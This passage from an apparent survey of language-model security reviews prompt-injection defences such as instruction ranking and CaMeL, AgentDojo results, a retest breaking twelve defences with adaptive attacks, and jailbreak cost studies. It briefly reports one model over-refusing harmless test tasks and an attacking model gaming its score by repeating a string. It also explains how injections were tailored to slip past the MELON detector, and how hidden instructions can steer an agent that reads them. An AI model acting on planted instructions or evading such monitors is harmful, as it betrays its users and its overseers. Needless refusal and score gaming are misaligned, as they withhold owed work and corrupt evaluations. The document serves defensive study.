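David C has less faith in lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He also warns against any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. Logging is more useful, since attackers usually need a few failed attempts before they succeed. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong thing to build it on.

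This complaint about how people use the analogy is fair, although Willison had given up on the easy fix long before. The comparison with SQL injection is right about the cause, since in both cases a developer mixes trusted and untrusted text in one string. It is misleading about the cure, at least inside the model, though something like a parameterised query is more promising outside it.

### AgentDojo, a test for agents

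To compare remedies, researchers need to measure how many attacks each one stops and how much useful work it prevents. An assistant that refuses to open any email is safe from attacks sent by email, but it can't do tasks that require reading email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test that measures both. It simulates an office account, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank, and gives a model tools for using them. The test has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. In the first version, combining these with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger's account, produced 629 attack cases.

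An attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal, such as moving money out of an account. Ordinary code checks this by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well. This gives researchers a much firmer definition of success than they had for jailbreaks.

In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after falling for the injection. That is no longer a safe generalisation. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack cases for each model. They measured these rates for models without any added defence:

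| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

The weakest model resisted most attacks, but it also failed most of its ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 did best at both resisting attacks and completing tasks. Claude Fable 5 would probably have completed more tasks if it hadn't refused so many harmless ones. It may have refused them because AgentDojo's tasks resemble a security test.

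Researchers independent of the companies made these measurements. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since AgentDojo's attacks may be too weak to beat it, and in large tests, attacks adapted to their targets have broken every leading model tested.

### Training models to rank instructions

One remedy is to train the model to give some sources priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in "kernel mode", with access to everything. Operating systems solved this problem by giving different programs different privileges. The paper proposes that models likewise follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. It cites SQL injection as a precedent, a comparison that worries the NCSC.

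According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, OpenAI's current order of priority is the system's safety policies, then the developer, then the user, then anything that comes from a tool. An email that an assistant fetches is in the last group, so the model should report or ignore any command inside it. The model learns this through reinforcement learning on examples where the sources disagree. The 2024 version had only three levels and used language models to grade the answers, whereas the new one uses simple programs.

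*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) explains why this is hard to train. A model may break the ranking only because it is bad at following instructions in general, and some conflicts are subtle. Models also learn shortcuts, such as refusing far too often. Even so, training on the paper's dataset raised average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1% with little loss of ability. OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, which uses a fixed set of attacks, became too easy to be informative.

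The best argument for ranking is that it lets the assistant read an email, decide what to do next, and handle requests that nobody planned for, without anyone having to write rules for each tool. A well-trained model can also detect odd content in a message, such as an unexpected change of bank details, that a rule based only on the message's source would miss.

But ranking still depends on what the model has learned, and attackers don't choose their messages at random. Willison objects that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. If each of 100 different messages has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

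More training data is not a reliable defense either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one. Perez and colleagues found similar repetition in 2022, when most of their automated questioner's successes came from a single idea about invisibility.

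### CaMeL and one email

The other remedy is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit what they can do when they succeed. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

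Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed this into a more complete system called CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it, and sends a reminder to that address. The subject and the text of the reminder are already in the program.
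2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. It accepts only something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and gives it the email's tags, because that is where the address came from. The privileged model sees neither.
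5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the security policy, which permits sending only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't on the user's trusted list, it asks the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but the model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards anything. The program was complete before anyone opened the email, much as a parameterised query is complete before the visitor's text arrives.

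A cleverer attacker can, without changing the program, get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's designers pointed out that the Dual LLM pattern does not prevent this. CaMeL guards against it by tagging the address as coming from an untrusted email, which makes the interpreter stop and ask the user.

Willison says he likes CaMeL partly because it builds on his own idea, but he also notes that someone has to write and update its policies. He adds that if the system asks for approval too often, users will start approving everything, including the attacker's address.

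Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant step, so a long job can run almost to the end before the interpreter blocks it. Their extension checks some policies before anything runs and sends the plan back for repair if it fails.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

CaMeL stops practically all attacks on AgentDojo, but three sets of results show that it also blocks a good deal of ordinary work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL's published figures for GPT-4o with their own run of the same model with no defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off and then on. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on all of AgentDojo.

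| Test | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all four settings | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, banking only (policies off, then on) | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Adapted rerun, all four settings | not given | 29.9% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the assistant completes between a third and a half fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

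Many of the lost tasks are ones that a strict policy can't permit. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill saved as a file. The amount and account number come from the file, which is untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. A looser policy would allow the payment, but it would also allow payment of a fake bill that an attacker had put in the file's place, because the origin of the data doesn't distinguish the two. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that several independently designed systems fail on cases like this, and treats the failures as a limit of the whole approach rather than a fault in any one design.

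Another banking task tells the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file. This was a clever way to do the task, but it again let an attacker who controlled the file's contents control the assistant's actions.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a separate set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs had no security policies switched on, so the loss comes only from writing the whole program in advance. Stricter policies would probably increase it.

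They also found that a CaMeL agent sometimes pasted untrusted text into its request when asking another CaMeL agent to send a message. The second agent treated the whole request, including that text, as trusted input from its user. Across the five models, this let 0.2% of attacks through, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Sending the untrusted text through a separate channel stopped these remaining attacks.

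Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, because they normally decide each click from what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever it might encounter, such as a cookie banner. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan but could still influence which branch the assistant took, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie banner. Policies help little here, because a click on a given spot could have almost any effect.

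The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero with a much simpler defence, a second model that strips suspicious instructions from tool outputs, and their assistant still completed 74.1% of its tasks. They took this as a sign that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its main protection doesn't depend on how an attacker words the message. If a CaMeL program has no step for forwarding mail, it won't forward any, whereas a filter that scores zero today could fail against a phrasing it has never seen.

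That makes CaMeL better for narrow jobs where mistakes are expensive, such as making payments, if someone can write sensible policies for it. Instruction ranking suits open-ended work better, as long as the assistant has little power to do harm. Developers can use both, since a CaMeL system still needs models and may as well use ones that resist prompt injection. Security researchers have tended to favour limits on the system. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 authors, from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, which proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. These designs are sound engineering, but they give up the general-purpose assistant that many companies would like to sell.

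### Injection in use, 2026

For several years most of the evidence came from demonstrations, which have continued. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. One method was to poison an agent's memory, which Greshake and colleagues had tried on a mock application three years earlier. In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

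The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports a case from December 2026 in which Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for sensitive local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company did this as part of its anti-abuse measures and says it will stop.

In most threat models for prompt injection, the attacker is a thief or a vandal. Here the sender was a business trying to protect its own service, and it may well have seen the prompts as a defence. The motive makes little difference to the person running the agent, because a stranger was still asking their software for their data.

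## The 2025 retest of twelve defences and the dispute over progress

CaMeL and a much simpler filter both scored perfectly on AgentDojo, whose attacks predate both defences. A real attacker could study the defence first. Cryptographers have judged ciphers on that assumption since 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system should not depend on secrecy, so that it would do no harm if the enemy captured it. Armies had begun to use ciphers in the field, where capture was a risk, and a key is far easier to replace than a whole system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system".

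Carlini and colleagues concluded that testing a new defence for a learned system with existing attacks proves little, because people tuned those attacks to beat older defences. Designers should work out what might defeat this particular defence and try it. They can never show that no attack works, only that they tried hard to find one and failed. Carlini had once tested defences against an attacker who didn't know about them, to show that some failed even then. He later regretted not making this purpose clear, and asked people not to cite his paper to justify such weak tests.

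### How image researchers learned the rule

Image researchers learned this by watching one defence after another fail. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) starts its account of the cycle with ten methods for detecting altered images, all of which Carlini and Wagner evaded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, and the researchers got past six of these completely and one partly.

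Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten before the classifier sees the picture. A tiny change to a pixel of 143 leaves the rounded value at 140, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it goes nowhere. The classifier is as easy to fool as before, but the attacker has lost the directions. Athalye and colleagues' solution was to run the picture through the rounding step as usual and ignore that step when computing the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the classifier, they use

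$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Rounding barely changes the picture, so the gradient at the rounded picture works well enough for the original. Four of the seven defences, used on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy against attacks like this. Adversarial training, which keeps generating new adversarial examples while the network learns, left it with 47% accuracy on a standard set of small pictures.

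Researchers seemed to learn this lesson. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Then Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence and had not adjusted it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit its target.

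Designers can obey a rule that every paper must include an adaptive attack without learning much about their defence, because they choose how hard to try and have an obvious reason to stop early. Reviewers don't always notice when the attack is weak. In 2024 Carlini changed one line of code and broke a defence that a top conference had accepted, then broke two corrected versions in the same way.

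### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved on to language models mostly left this lesson behind, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Designers were testing defences on fixed lists of prompts that had worked on some older model, or running a general-purpose search such as GCG without adapting it. The researchers considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. In October 2025 they published a retest of twelve defences, chosen to cover four approaches:

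- Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a search has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that screen what goes in or comes out.
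- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The twelve defences were not a random sample, so the results can't show what share of all defences would fail. The retest also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen test cases. This omission might look like favouritism, since five of the fourteen authors had helped design CaMeL, but the group also broke StruQ and Prompt Sandwiching, which each had one of the fourteen among their designers.

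Every attack repeated the same loop, in which the attacker proposes an input, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and uses them to make new ones. The four families differ in who or what does the proposing:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to pick better tokens, as Zou's search does.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for the ones that score well.
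- Search attacks ask a language model to keep rewriting the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human attackers write their own attempts and revise them after seeing what happens.

The researchers used whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They reached success rates of about 90% or more against ten of the twelve, although the rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero. The success rate was lowest against PIGuard, at 71%. The result for Data Sentinel is hard to compare with the others, because the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the one assigned and still pass the hidden test. The attack did this with over 80% accuracy, about what it could achieve with no defence.

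The most quoted comparison is between fixed and search attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% under their own search attack. The 1% overstates Spotlighting's effect because it was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% of the fixed attacks succeeded with Spotlighting, compared with 30% with no defence.

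| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
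| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the one with no defence. Anyone relying on that result would have concluded that the model needed no protection, but the search attack succeeded against it three times in four. GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the headline figure. The researchers believe that a bigger budget would raise the success rate against it too, which is plausible, but they didn't show this.

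The search could make up to 800 queries per case, but the median successful search needed between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

The results for MELON show what an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent tries the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to an injection. On one open model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no details of MELON. When given those details, the attacking model wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

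One fair objection is that the attackers in these tests could see how the target responded and, in the tests of the filters, also got the filter's confidence score. Someone who hides instructions in a web page usually can't watch a stranger's assistant read it. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. But a real attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it, much as spammers could open their own Hotmail accounts.

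### The contest and two ways of counting

For the human attacks, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, using AgentDojo tasks, ten models and five defences. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know whether a defence was in place, but together they beat all 40 challenges.

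People and the search attack both tried 29 of the same scenarios. People succeeded on all 29 and the search on 69%. The comparison is a little unfair to the search, because it ran once per scenario, while the humans were credited with a scenario if any participant succeeded. Three participants each attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, no more than 2.4% of them succeeded on any model. For these figures, the contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, which the automated tests did not require. The attack success rate was therefore 100% when measured by scenario and a few percent when measured by attempt. The 100% figure is usually more relevant for a product with millions of users, because once one person finds a text that works, everyone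 else can copy it.

Scoring also caused problems. One attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, and warn that model judges can be fooled. They advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to know where it is weak, and then to make it easy for others to try.

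### Who can do this work

Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The others came from ETH Zürich, Northeastern University and smaller organisations. Competitors don't often publish together, and the paper is more credible because they did so even though one of Google's own products failed in it.

Some of the work would be hard to do elsewhere, because the reinforcement-learning attacks used a private model with no safety training, which a university can't simply buy, and few academic groups have $20,000 for prizes. Many more people could run the search attack, because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks. In April 2026, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* described a similar attacker, which evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds, and reported more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups.

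Automation may widen access further. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can break published image defences by themselves. In 2025 the best group of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises, but only 37% of the real ones. These results already weaken Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and agents have since become much more capable.

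### The charge of no progress

Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who both worked on the retest, had by then co-written a paper making a broader complaint. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, which first appeared at a 2025 security workshop, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that research on attacks had become less productive since it turned to language models. They retitled the paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The new title goes further than the abstract, in which they warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

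Rando and colleagues claim that the problems researchers now study are less clearly defined, harder to solve, and harder to evaluate. Unlearning, or making a model forget something, illustrates all three. The original task was to remove the influence of one training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. Exact methods for this exist, and anyone can check the result for a small model by training another without the example.

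Developers now want a chatbot to forget how to make biological weapons. The earlier definition of forgetting no longer applies, because no list of training examples contains that knowledge and nothing else. The task is harder because the model should still be good at virology, and because an attacker who has the parameters can train the knowledge back in. It is also harder to evaluate, because nobody can afford to train a second large model for comparison. A model's refusal to answer is little evidence that it has forgotten, as ChatGPT's memorised text had shown.

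Even the older and simpler problem of defending against adversarial changes to images remains unsolved. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training still works against small changes, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers ordinary accuracy and doesn't protect against other kinds of change. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't solve a problem this well defined, they have little hope of solving less well-defined ones.

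They also set out several replies to their own argument, and there is now more evidence on each than when they first wrote.

### Toy problems and real ones

One reply is that the problems look harder because they are now realistic. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 about toy problems with no plausible attacker. Researchers could have studied a toy version of jailbreaking, for instance one in which the attacker can add only a few words at the start of a request, but most preferred to study attackers who can type anything.

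The subject has indeed changed, and Alibaba's injections and the criminals' tools of 2026 are not toy problems. But the toy problems were useful. Carlini and colleagues had argued that a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, so a simple test can at least rule out a defence.

The messy problem may be easier in some ways. An image classifier has to give the right answer for every altered picture, whereas the designer of an email assistant can remove its ability to send money. The April 2026 tests give a small example. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and three leading models with their default safety settings leaked all the secrets hidden in their instructions. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

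Those attacks weren't a random sample, so zero successes in 15,000 doesn't show that the true success rate is below about 0.02%, and a cleverer attacker might do better. The task is also unusually easy to defend with code because the developer knows the secret and can check for it, whereas nobody can write a similar check for dangerous chemistry advice.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to deal with than adversarial images, since a chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split the question into parts that each look harmless.

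### Newer models and the worst case

Another reply is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true, but say that the progress is in the average case and that the worst case has barely improved.

Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past an old model, one in 10,000 gets past its successor, and attempts are independent. Someone who tries once is a hundred times less likely to succeed against the new model. For someone who tries 500 times, the chance of at least one success falls from 99% to about 5%. But an attacker whose software makes 50,000 attempts still has a 99% chance against the new model. The average case has improved a hundredfold, while the worst case is unchanged except that it takes more attempts to reach.

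In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, for certain kinds of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. Yet AISI also found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher said that some companies' latest models took about half an hour to break and others about five hours, and that the difference came mainly from how much effort the company had put into safeguards, not from how capable the model was.

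Results from 2026 are mixed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and the models resisted most attempts. That study measured average-case resistance, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model for less than about $14,000. Attacks succeeded against the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and the costs across the four differed more than a hundredfold.

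Experts who attacked the cyber safeguards directly got further. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's documentation, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

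That result probably doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result on the same model. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI tested the model after release. The two groups were also doing different things. A model can withstand a set of attacks up to a certain price and still be broken by a specialist who designs a new one.

The position paper's title is too strong if making attacks take more effort counts as progress, as it should to a security researcher. For this reason, Lowd and Meek measured spam attacks by the number of queries they took. A burglar with enough time can open most safes, but people still pay more for safes that take longer to open. The title is easier to defend if it refers only to published research. If the improvement comes mostly from companies spending money on safeguards, twelve academic and commercial defences can fail a retest while the best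 products get harder to break.

The high cost of an attack is less reassuring where a single success would be a disaster. A $14,000 price would deter most people who want a chatbot to misbehave, but not a well-funded group that wants a biological weapon.

### Whether layers are enough

The remaining reply is that a perfect defence is unnecessary if several imperfect ones together make failure rare enough. Companies increasingly combine model training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring.

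The retest gives limited support to layered defences. Its attacks got past combinations of filters as well as single ones, but Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which suggests that layers delay determined attackers but do not stop them.

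Newer defence papers at least test for this. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its layers stopped 94% of injections in a fixed test and 87% when the attackers set out to break them. That is a far smaller drop than any in the table above, but the designers ran the test themselves, with a fairly small model as one of the attackers. They also point out that an attacker who sees only the assistant's reply has trouble learning from it if the reply looks ordinary whether or not the injection worked. In November, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) took it as settled that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows it and adapts. Its attacker was a second language model that revised its prompts after reading each reply.

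Rando and colleagues' main worry about layers is that outsiders can test a system less as it becomes more complicated and secret. They point to other areas of security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up. AISI is a government institute with special access, so an academic with an ordinary account has little chance of checking whether such a fix worked.

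Kerckhoffs' rule requires a company's filters to work even if someone publishes them, but the company doesn't have to publish them itself. It can keep the details private and still give testers full knowledge of them, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for contests with human attackers. Secrecy then makes more work for attackers, and the company doesn't mistake that for strength in the filters themselves.

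### Asking papers to state their purpose

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it serves real-world security or scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it accordingly. A security paper can address a vaguely defined problem if the possible harm is clear and immediate. For example, showing that a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon is worthwhile even if nobody can measure "harmfulness" exactly. A scientific paper should choose a narrow, formally defined problem so that others can compare methods and build on the result, even if real attackers would never work under its constraints.

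The proposal would have cleared up some of the older disputes. For example, TextFooler's limits on word changes are reasonable in a scientific test but make very little sense as a description of a spammer. The proposal would also discourage researchers from using the urgency of the problem to justify a loose definition and then reporting success rates to a tenth of a percent.

The retest itself is harder to classify, though a sensible reviewer would accept it. It shows that particular security claims were false, which is useful to anyone about to install one of these products. But it provides little evidence about what a real attack would cost. The researchers also warn that their figures aren't comparable across defences, so the retest doesn't provide a scientific measurement either.

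Stating a purpose is also easy, and it could become a formality unless reviewers ask who the attacker is in a security paper and what result would have proved a scientific paper wrong. This happened with adaptive attacks on image defences, which designers learned to include in every paper, and Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they tested.

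## How NLP security organised itself, and what studies of its practice found

Reviewers can ask who the attacker is only if some of them know security. The main NLP conferences belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's international society. The ACL has special interest groups on subjects such as annotation and biomedical text, but it had none on security until 2023.

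### SIGSEC and its first workshop

The proposal for SIGSEC, ACL's special interest group on NLP security, dates from 21 July 2023, according to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025). Zou and colleagues posted their jailbreak suffixes six days later. SIGSEC announced itself that autumn, aiming to give ACL members who worked on security a community, to represent NLP in a fast-growing field, and to bridge information security and computational linguistics. The announcement added that security researchers were already pursuing that link. They were well ahead, since TextBugger and the first studies of training-data extraction had all appeared at security conferences.

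SIGSEC's president, Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen and the chipmaker NVIDIA, had also helped interview red teamers for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. The group began with online talks, including one on how much of a text can be recovered from its embedding and another on real exploits against applications built on language models.

The first workshop, LLMSEC (LLM stands for large language model), took place in Vienna on 1 August 2025, alongside ACL's annual conference. Its call for papers described the subject as how an adversary can make text models behave in "unintended and harmful ways". The idea of an adversary comes from security, while "unintended" is closer to how alignment researchers talk. The call also invited "war stories", a cybersecurity tradition in which people describe a real investigation without having to supply new measurements. Borrowing this tradition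 was sensible because much of what defenders know is never tested in experiments.

The organisers received 34 submissions and accepted 16, six as talks and ten as posters, though the printed proceedings contain only 15. Some of the papers would have suited an ordinary NLP workshop. One tested whether noise in the text of a maths problem leads a model to wrong answers, which is closer to Jia and Liang's work on distracting sentences than to the study of attackers. Another studied safety filters that rely too heavily on keywords, the fault that Hosseini and colleagues had found in Perspective eight years earlier.

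In their introduction, the organisers admitted that NLP researchers aren't automatically experts in security, nor security practitioners in linguistics. They also described a divide between companies, which see and deflect advanced attacks without sharing the details, and academics, who discover new kinds of attack.

SIGSEC had promised an annual workshop, but there is little sign of a second one. LLMSEC is not among the 18 workshops that EACL's *Workshops* lists for the society's European conference in March 2026, nor is it in ACL's programme for its main conference that July. The group's page in the society's archive, *Special Interest Group for Security*, lists only the 2025 event. The newest of the 13 threads on the group's mailing list, ACL SIGSEC, is the LLMSEC call for papers from March 2025. This does not rule out a meeting elsewhere, and members may prefer the group's Slack channel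 to the mailing list.

Work on the subject itself has continued. The July conference hosted the seventh workshop on privacy in NLP and the sixth on trustworthy NLP, both series older than SIGSEC. *Foundations of Language Model Security*, a workshop at the European machine-learning conference EurIPS, included talks on agents, privacy and research ethics. In June 2026 a security meeting at Stanford opened with a session on prompt injection, where Milad Nasr presented the retest of twelve defences. Johann Rehberger, who looks for flaws in commercial AI products, gave a keynote at the same meeting, as he had at LLMSEC.

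### AISec and SaTML

Security researchers have had their own workshop, AISec, since 2008, 17 years before LLMSEC. It takes place alongside the ACM's main security conference. AISec published Huang, Joseph and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2011, Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten detectors of altered images in 2017, and Greshake and colleagues' work on indirect prompt injection in 2023.

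SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, first met in February 2023. It is a full conference, so researchers working between machine learning and security can publish there without presenting their work as a side topic of either field. It also welcomes papers that criticise or organise existing research, such as Meeus and colleagues' study of faulty membership-inference tests.

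Researchers could therefore publish new attacks on chatbots before SIGSEC existed. SIGSEC's advantage is that its hosts work on language. One of LLMSEC's four keynotes was about linguistic diversity, which security researchers had mostly not studied.

### Eighty papers from NLP venues

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether NLP researchers who publish on security follow the norms of security research. The study came from within the NLP security community, as Derczynski is a co-author and two other co-authors gave keynotes at LLMSEC.

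The norm that Lent and colleagues discuss most is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker first, gives it an agreed time to respond, and then publishes the flaw with advice on how to deal with it. The delay matters because attackers often act faster than defenders can. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers used more than half of the widely exploited flaws against victims within a day of disclosure. Defenders also have alerts to sort and systems to run, and often can't install a fix until their next scheduled update. Researchers benefit from disclosure too, because companies pay rewards and publish rankings of people who report flaws to them.

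Lent and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the society's archive, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and checked titles and abstracts by hand. (A backdoor is a hidden fault, usually planted by poisoning, that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.) They found 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

They then coded each paper by hand. For ethics, they looked first for a dedicated section, then read the parts where authors usually reflect on their work, then searched the whole text for words beginning with "ethic". For disclosure, they read the likely sections and footnotes and searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They followed every link to code to check whether it led to anything.

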